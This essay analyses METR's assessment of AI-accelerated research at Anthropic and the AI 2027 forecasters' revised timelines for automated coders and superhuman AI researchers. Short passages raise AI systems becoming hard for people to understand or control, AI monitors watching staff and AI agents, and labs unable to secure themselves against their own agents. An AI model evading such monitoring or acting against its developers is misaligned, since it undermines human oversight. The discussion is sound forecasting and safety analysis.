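The estimate has risen with newer models. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so outsiders may never get to test one of the models behind METR's figure.

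### How solid is the doubling?

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that nearly every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one odd benchmark, but all the versions could still share a problem.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that part of the recent gain was a one-off jump, because Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models and a bigger run usually brings such a jump in ability. He estimates that the underlying rate of progress is 1.4 times the old one. For example, if scores used to rise 10 points a year and then rose 19, but 5 of those points came from the jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year.

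How much to subtract depends on whether earlier progress included similar jumps. If every few models came from a much bigger run, the jumps belong in the trend, and removing only the latest one makes recent progress look slower than it was. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies instead that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. This may well be true, but readers would have to accept evidence they can't see.

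Anthropic's speedup looks smaller when we compare its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. If it was catching up, the best AI available might have improved less than Anthropic's models did.

Industry-wide figures can mislead in the opposite direction, by showing an acceleration when no single company's growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster each year because Anthropic makes up more of it. If one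 company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third.

METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, such as a coding problem with a right answer, and that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. It also cautions that growth during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But tests can also miss real progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

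### Did AI cause it?

AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Epoch fitted steady and accelerating curves to past data and compared how well they predicted results not used in the fitting. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a new kind of AI. METR therefore had to rule out other causes before crediting AI with a speedup.

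METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computation than before, but steady growth produces only steady progress. Going by Anthropic's example, computation would have to grow 27-fold in a year instead of threefold to double the pace of progress while algorithms improved at their usual rate. METR had the company's training figures, so it could check this conclusion more directly than most of its others.

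Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that they can't explain why the faster pace lasted. The timing is at least consistent with AI taking over as the main cause, since the speedup seems to begin around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

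In interviews, researchers described using AI to test many more ideas than they could have tried alone. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain does not equal the company's speedup. METR (2026) had criticised the survey in Anthropic's February report for similar reasons.

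Kwa (2026) made a more careful estimate of individual uplift, based on the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa put this increase into several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research, and all of them implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, although AI can easily write ten lines where one would do. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

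METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled. The increase is then equal to the old pace, so AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, and AI made progress

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In the terms of *AI 2027*, with computing power responsible for half of ordinary progress, this corresponds to a progress multiplier of a little over 2. If AI caused all of the acceleration, the multiplier would be 3. OpenBrain has a multiplier of 2 to 3 in January 2027, so by this measure Anthropic was about three months ahead of the story.

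METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, a lack of data or diminishing returns from better algorithms. It found none that was significant, though it says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't examine the reasoning. If they could, the finding would count against one of the main objections to a fast takeoff.

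### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In return for access, METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR could still tell readers how much access it had and which conclusions depended on redacted material.

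Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that explaining exactly what is driving the speedup would help other developers go faster.

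This is a good reason to hide the methods, but a weaker reason to hide every forecast and every estimate of the speedup's size, since a rival learns little from a number without the method behind it. Anthropic could also show the full report to a government or a second evaluator without publishing it.

Readers therefore depend heavily on METR's judgement, and there are some reasons to trust it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. But team members disagreed about parts of the evidence, and outsiders can't tell which side had the better argument.

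### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy has a threshold at roughly this point, where AI helps to double the pace of progress. Its August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR read both the public report and a private version, and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. Zinner reports that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

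Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would have assumed a smaller number, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. Even with data up to October, the confidence interval for the speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

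By November the case was stronger. After reading METR's new report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. METR's best guess was that the pace had doubled and that AI had caused most of the acceleration, which seems to match what the policy describes.

Whether Anthropic meets the policy's other conditions is open to disagreement. Progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, by the calculation above, which falls short. With the same 80%, the pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to meet this condition, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. Both calculations depend on the 80% figure, which is the number METR was least able to explain in public.

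Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace also depends on which earlier period it uses as the baseline, which is the fastest pace it has seen without much help from AI. In August the company was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had come mainly from causes other than AI. If some of that faster period counts towards the baseline, Anthropic has to go faster still to double it. Finally, the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. METR found no bottleneck, which supports this but not conclusively.

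Anthropic changed its public position within days. On 2 November, it warned in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that this model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, Anthropic said in an amended filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

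The last two statements are consistent. The pace of progress is a property of a series of models, so no single model can show that the pace has doubled. A single model could meet the policy's other research condition by replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, but Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to doing that.

Relying on expectations makes sense for a safety policy, because benchmarks confirm a faster pace only months after the research that caused it. But this reliance makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it kept out of METR's public report. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so the filing may reflect caution as much as a firm belief that the pace has doubled.

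McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress at Anthropic, new safety measures and the company's position on the threshold. On 12 November Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A week later Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

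The filing warns that as Claude does more of Anthropic's research, the company may lose sight of some processes, which people could then struggle to understand or control. Under its policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems. This monitoring relies on some of the same technology that makes the work hard to follow, so it matters whether outside reviewers can check the monitors too.

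### What AI still could not do alone

None of this evidence shows AI running its own research programme. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, and that there were signs fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of independence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are a small sample, and the companies behind both models have since released stronger ones. The papers'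 authors may also have been strict judges because they had already answered the same questions themselves. But the result fits METR's finding that AI does much of the work of research but can't yet direct it.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical and argues that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading does not directly contradict METR's, since it concerns a different company and harder tasks, and METR warns that its index leaves out messy work.

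A company can also make faster progress while AI's success rate on whole research projects stays flat. Suppose a researcher used to test two ideas a month, and AI now does enough of the coding to let them test ten. If the extra ideas are less promising and the number of useful ones only doubles, the company makes twice as much progress, even if the AI has never chosen an idea or completed a project alone.

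Anthropic was therefore further along in speed than in autonomy. Its progress multiplier was similar to OpenBrain's when Agent-2 arrives, but staff still had to supervise the quarter of the work that Claude led, much as OpenBrain's staff had to manage the weaker Agent-1. Neither the automation index nor METR's assessment shows that Anthropic had a superhuman coder, because neither measures how quickly an agent finishes a coding task without help.

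## The AI Futures Model: redefined milestones and moving forecast dates

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their forecast dates earlier, Lifland by about three years. Since April 2025 they have revised their forecasts several times, moving the dates in both directions, replacing the model that produces them and redefining the first milestone. As a result, dates they gave in different months often refer to different things.

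### Dating the superhuman coder in 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. One extends the trend in METR's time horizons until the horizon is long enough for an SC. Their estimates of that length differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. If horizons double every five months, this difference alone puts their dates more than two and a half years apart.

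Lifland and Jurkovic called the other method "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with the date when AI masters the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to close each gap between those tasks and the real job. They estimated those times at the 2024 rate of progress, then shortened them to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

The model's median date for the SC was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model had flaws he hadn't found. Both dates are later than 2027. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out, and that the medians were somewhat later. Both can be true because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive later.

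### titotal's objection to the curve

The best-known criticism of this forecast came from a blogger, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The main target was a version of the time-horizon trend that grows faster than exponentially, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time for all the doublings that will ever happen is

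d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. The capability of today's AI therefore has surprisingly little effect on the date. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Horizon at the start | Each doubling 10% faster | Every doubling takes five months |
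|---|---|---|
| One hour | 34 months | 55 months |
| One minute | 42 months | 84 months |
| One second | 45 months | 114 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that could manage only one-second tasks would be 11 months behind one that could manage one-hour tasks, compared with almost five years if doublings were steady. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the measurements, and titotal thought Lifland and Jurkovic had given too little reason for choosing the accelerating one.

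Their argument for acceleration is that people can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that matched people at everything would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doublings would never reach. The step from one-year to two-year projects may also require fewer new skills than the step from one hour to two. These are reasonable grounds for expecting the trend to speed up at some point, but they don't show that the speedup has already started or that 10% is the right number.

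Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out, and released a revised model on 8 June 2025. According to titotal, the revision addressed some of the objections but not most. Lifland and his colleagues later accepted part of the criticism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the disagreement over acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons to predict AI timelines, because it can lead to vastly different forecasts. Lifland also writes there that his own forecast of 2030 now looks closer to the truth than the model's forecast of December 2028.

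### From the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces. It has four main milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): The leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
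- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The automated coder (AC) replaces the superhuman coder (SC), which had to meet exact conditions for speed, number of copies and compute use. An AI that could do all of a company's coding, but only 10 times as fast as its best engineer, wouldn't be an SC because the definition requires 30 times. If faster chips tripled its speed, it could become an SC without getting any better at programming. The AC definition avoids these cut-offs. It depends instead on whether the company would be hurt more by losing its human programmers or by losing the use of AI for coding.

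A company at the AC level might still want to keep its engineers. If AI alone produced 10 units of useful code a day, people alone produced 1, and the two together produced 12, the company would choose AI over people but prefer to have both. However, the AI must be able to do every kind of coding task, because one essential task left undone would hold up all the others.

This definition is weak because it depends on a choice that no company has to make. An outsider can time an agent and count how many are running, but can only guess what executives would give up if they had to choose. Their answer might depend on whether they trusted the AI as well as on how good it was.

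Lifland regards the SC as a somewhat harder milestone than the AC, so a forecaster who moved from 2030 for the SC to 2030 for the AC would be pushing their timeline back slightly.

### Why the dates moved back, then forward

The new model calculates how much effective compute each milestone needs, then simulates how quickly a company gets there using its chips, its staff and its own AI. Its dates for full automation of coding are about three to five years later than those of the old model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes much of the difference to the new model assuming a smaller AI speedup of research before coding is fully automated than the old model did.

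Some of the press reported the later dates as a retreat from a firm prediction of AGI in 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises the team's January 2026 reply that they had never been confident in that year. The forecasters' own dates also moved less than the model's. Lifland's forecast moved from 2030 for the SC to early 2032 for the AC.

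Three months later, the forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that agentic coding had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. At Kokotajlo's new rate, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55.

Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. This part of the change is a judgement about what an AC needs, so it could be wrong even if the trend in horizons continues as he expects.

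Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to the commercial success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They noted that some researchers they respect at AI companies expected automated research even sooner than they did.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By August 2026 the team had two alternatives to time horizons for estimating how much effective compute an AC requires. These were coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI) and revenue. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods, and the model combined the results. Uplift got the most weight.

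**Time horizon** is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does. But nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. The forecast also depends heavily on whether the trend accelerates, as titotal's criticism showed.

**Coding uplift.** The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so subtracting 1 leaves only the benefit. The time until the AC is then

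time = D × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is uplift today, A is the uplift an AC would provide, and D is how many months the benefit takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for uplift today, 20 for the AC and five months for the doubling time. The benefit therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings:

5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028.

The result isn't very sensitive to the uplift at the AC level. The full model's median case uses 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by less than four months. Today's uplift and the doubling time matter more. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the AC would arrive in spring 2030. If it were 2 and the benefit doubled every 3.5 months, the AC would arrive around November 2027.

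The evidence for both numbers is mixed. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's staff surveys, average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The benefit (uplift minus 1) grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Part of that rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

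Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo notes that this matters less for the doubling time if the bias hasn't grown much. For example, if people always reported three times the true benefit, the real uplift would have risen from about 1.08 to 2, so the benefit would still have grown 12-fold. But people may exaggerate more when a new tool is impressive, in which case the true doubling time is longer. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and another researcher he respects, Ryan Greenblatt, thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested.

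The full model calculates uplift at the AC level from the range of difficulty among coding tasks, so it doesn't require a separate estimate. It also makes uplift grow faster than exponentially as AI approaches full automation, when people are doing only the last few tasks and each further task AI takes over helps more.

Annualised revenue at the leading AI developers has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship, then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. If that were ten times today's figure, for example, the company would need another 15 points, which would take a year at the August rate of progress.

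Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than to train new models. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 15 months instead of 12.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, however, the forecasters admit they may have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs. The methods also share assumptions about how quickly effective compute grows, so an error there would affect all of them.

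### The forecasts by author

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | – | 2030 | – |
| Around January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

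The dates are medians, except that in November the forecasters said only that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

The ranges around the August medians are wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three thought an AC could arrive within a year, but Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 44 years.

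Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead started from the same model but adjusted its forecast differently. Kokotajlo mostly kept the result, moving it one month earlier because progress seemed to be about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his date later to allow for a shortage of training data and for unknown mistakes, as he had in 2025. Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he lowered the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

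Halstead also worried that AI might become good enough at coding but remain too unreliable or badly aligned for a company to trust it with the work. Uplift would then stop growing at its old rate. This would delay the AC, because its definition depends on what a company would choose to do.

The August update also changed how the model simulates takeoff after the AC. It now includes the training run a company needs before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead set a minimum gap of six months between the AC and TED-AI, to allow for delays the model might omit. In most simulations he also capped the gap at two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip production.

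These dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The three have forecast on this assumption since August, but their earlier forecasts were unclear about it. A treaty, a regulation or a voluntary pause could therefore delay every milestone without showing that their model was wrong.

### November 2026: the shift to 2027

METR's report changed the forecasts more than anything else that year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

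The 1.7 figure comes from METR's estimates that the pace had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Both estimates are uncertain, so the 1.7 figure is too.

The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
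| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-driven takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-times speedup | February 2027 |

The July date for research uplift assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, so the whole speedup happened in 12 months. The December date relies on staff surveys, which imply that some of the speedup happened before those 12 months. If the speedup started lower, it must have grown faster to reach the same level, so the SAR comes sooner.

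In the last method, the model runs many simulated futures with different inputs, and the forecasters discard those that don't match what METR found. If Kokotajlo had run 10,000 simulations in August, fewer than 400 would have had a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. In the remaining simulations, AI progress is usually about to accelerate sharply, which is why the median for an SAR is only three months away.

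Keeping only the simulations that also had a speedup of 1.2 in May makes the date later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the speedup grows even faster in most of the simulations chosen to match November alone. February 2027 is therefore probably too early, even if METR is right about the speedup.

Another reason to doubt February is that in the median surviving simulation, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with answers that can be checked. But METR concluded that AI still couldn't make the most important contributions to model training by itself, and researchers often have to choose between ideas long before anyone can check which is better.

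The dates fall in a fairly narrow range, from early 2027 to mid-2028, but that range doesn't reflect all the uncertainty. Most of the methods use figures from Anthropic, and two depend on reports from its staff or its models. If Anthropic's recent progress turned out to be a temporary spurt, several of the dates would move later together.

A result that a model considered very unlikely can also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose there was a 4% chance that AI had caused a 1.7-times speedup. Suppose also that METR would report such a speedup 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that it was real, after METR reported it, would then be

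(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

That is a big increase from 4%, but the speedup would still probably not be real. The numbers for METR's reliability are only illustrative. The case for a larger shift is that the August model was too confident, and Lifland and colleagues mostly take this view. They explore what the model got wrong but reach no firm conclusion.

Zvi changed his forecast less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that people who changed their minds so much because of METR should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly they were advancing.

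Anthropic's redactions to METR's report make it hard for outsiders to settle the disagreement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". It also quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much".

The forecasters want AI companies to pause or slow down, and they want an international agreement to follow. They also think that if an American company trains an SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights, so building an SAR first would not guarantee a long lead.

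### Is AI ahead of AI 2027 or behind it?

The team has also compared real progress with the scenario, and has published several results that seem to conflict:

| Date | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the scenario's pace | Numerical predictions for 2025 |
| July 2026 | About 75% | The same predictions, with more data |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | An updated set of predictions |
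| November 2026 | Five months ahead | How much AI speeds up progress at Anthropic |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means as fast as in the story, then averaged across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75%, so the choice of average matters about as much as the later change in the data.

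The individual results vary a lot:

- *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, but the leading company in the story reached that value in June.
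- Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the team had published. The graph contained an error.

The estimate of research uplift fell behind the scenario because Lifland and Kokotajlo decided that AI had been less useful in early 2025 than they originally thought. Their estimate for the end of the year was then about the same as their original estimate for its start. So AI really was behind, but uplift had not necessarily stopped growing.

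A pace can be turned into a date, because the scenario came out in April 2025 and its takeoff begins around January 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of that speed, the same progress takes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which puts the start of takeoff in December 2027. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down. When they allowed for this, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

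The 70–90% in August isn't directly comparable with the 65%, because the team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress was slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Some of the apparent improvement may come from removing old misses.

These percentages also leave out much of the race. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that China had probably not merged its AI projects, although in the story it does so by mid-2026. The best Chinese models were about four months behind on the Epoch index, which may understate the real gap, so the six-month gap in the story looks about right. The forecasters also doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had security as good as OpenBrain's, since neither could protect itself against its own AI agents.

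The "five months ahead" figure from November is a much narrower measure. It compares when AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a given amount with when AI provides the same speedup in the story. A company could be ahead on this measure but behind on benchmarks, revenue or data centres. The figure also depends on how we convert the story's progress multipliers into overall progress. If algorithms account for half of ordinary progress, Anthropic was only about three months ahead.

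### Slower forecasts

Other forecasters expect these levels to take decades. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

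The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is closer to TED-AI than to the AC or the SAR, so we can't compare the panel's 2050 date with Kokotajlo's date for an AC. But even the lowest of the team's November forecasts, a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028, implies much faster progress than the panel's forecast.

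The gap is partly because the panel answered in April and May, six months before METR's report, and partly because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Neither reason seems enough to explain a difference of more than 20 years. The panel probably also expects a much longer delay between AI that does well on tests and AI that beats professionals in every office job.

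AI progress over the last 18 months favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares earlier forecasts with what happened and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18.

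This is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than 2050, but weaker evidence for 2027. Someone can underestimate how quickly benchmark scores will rise and still be right that the last few abilities will take a long time. Naam thinks the benchmarks themselves are the problem, because testers favour tasks with clear right answers. He reports that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

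If he is right, using time horizons to forecast the AC gives dates that are too early. His evidence is less damaging to the uplift method, because an AI that often fails to finish long tasks alone can still make the engineer supervising it much faster. But an AC has to cover every coding task without that engineer, so the AI would eventually have to stop failing at them.
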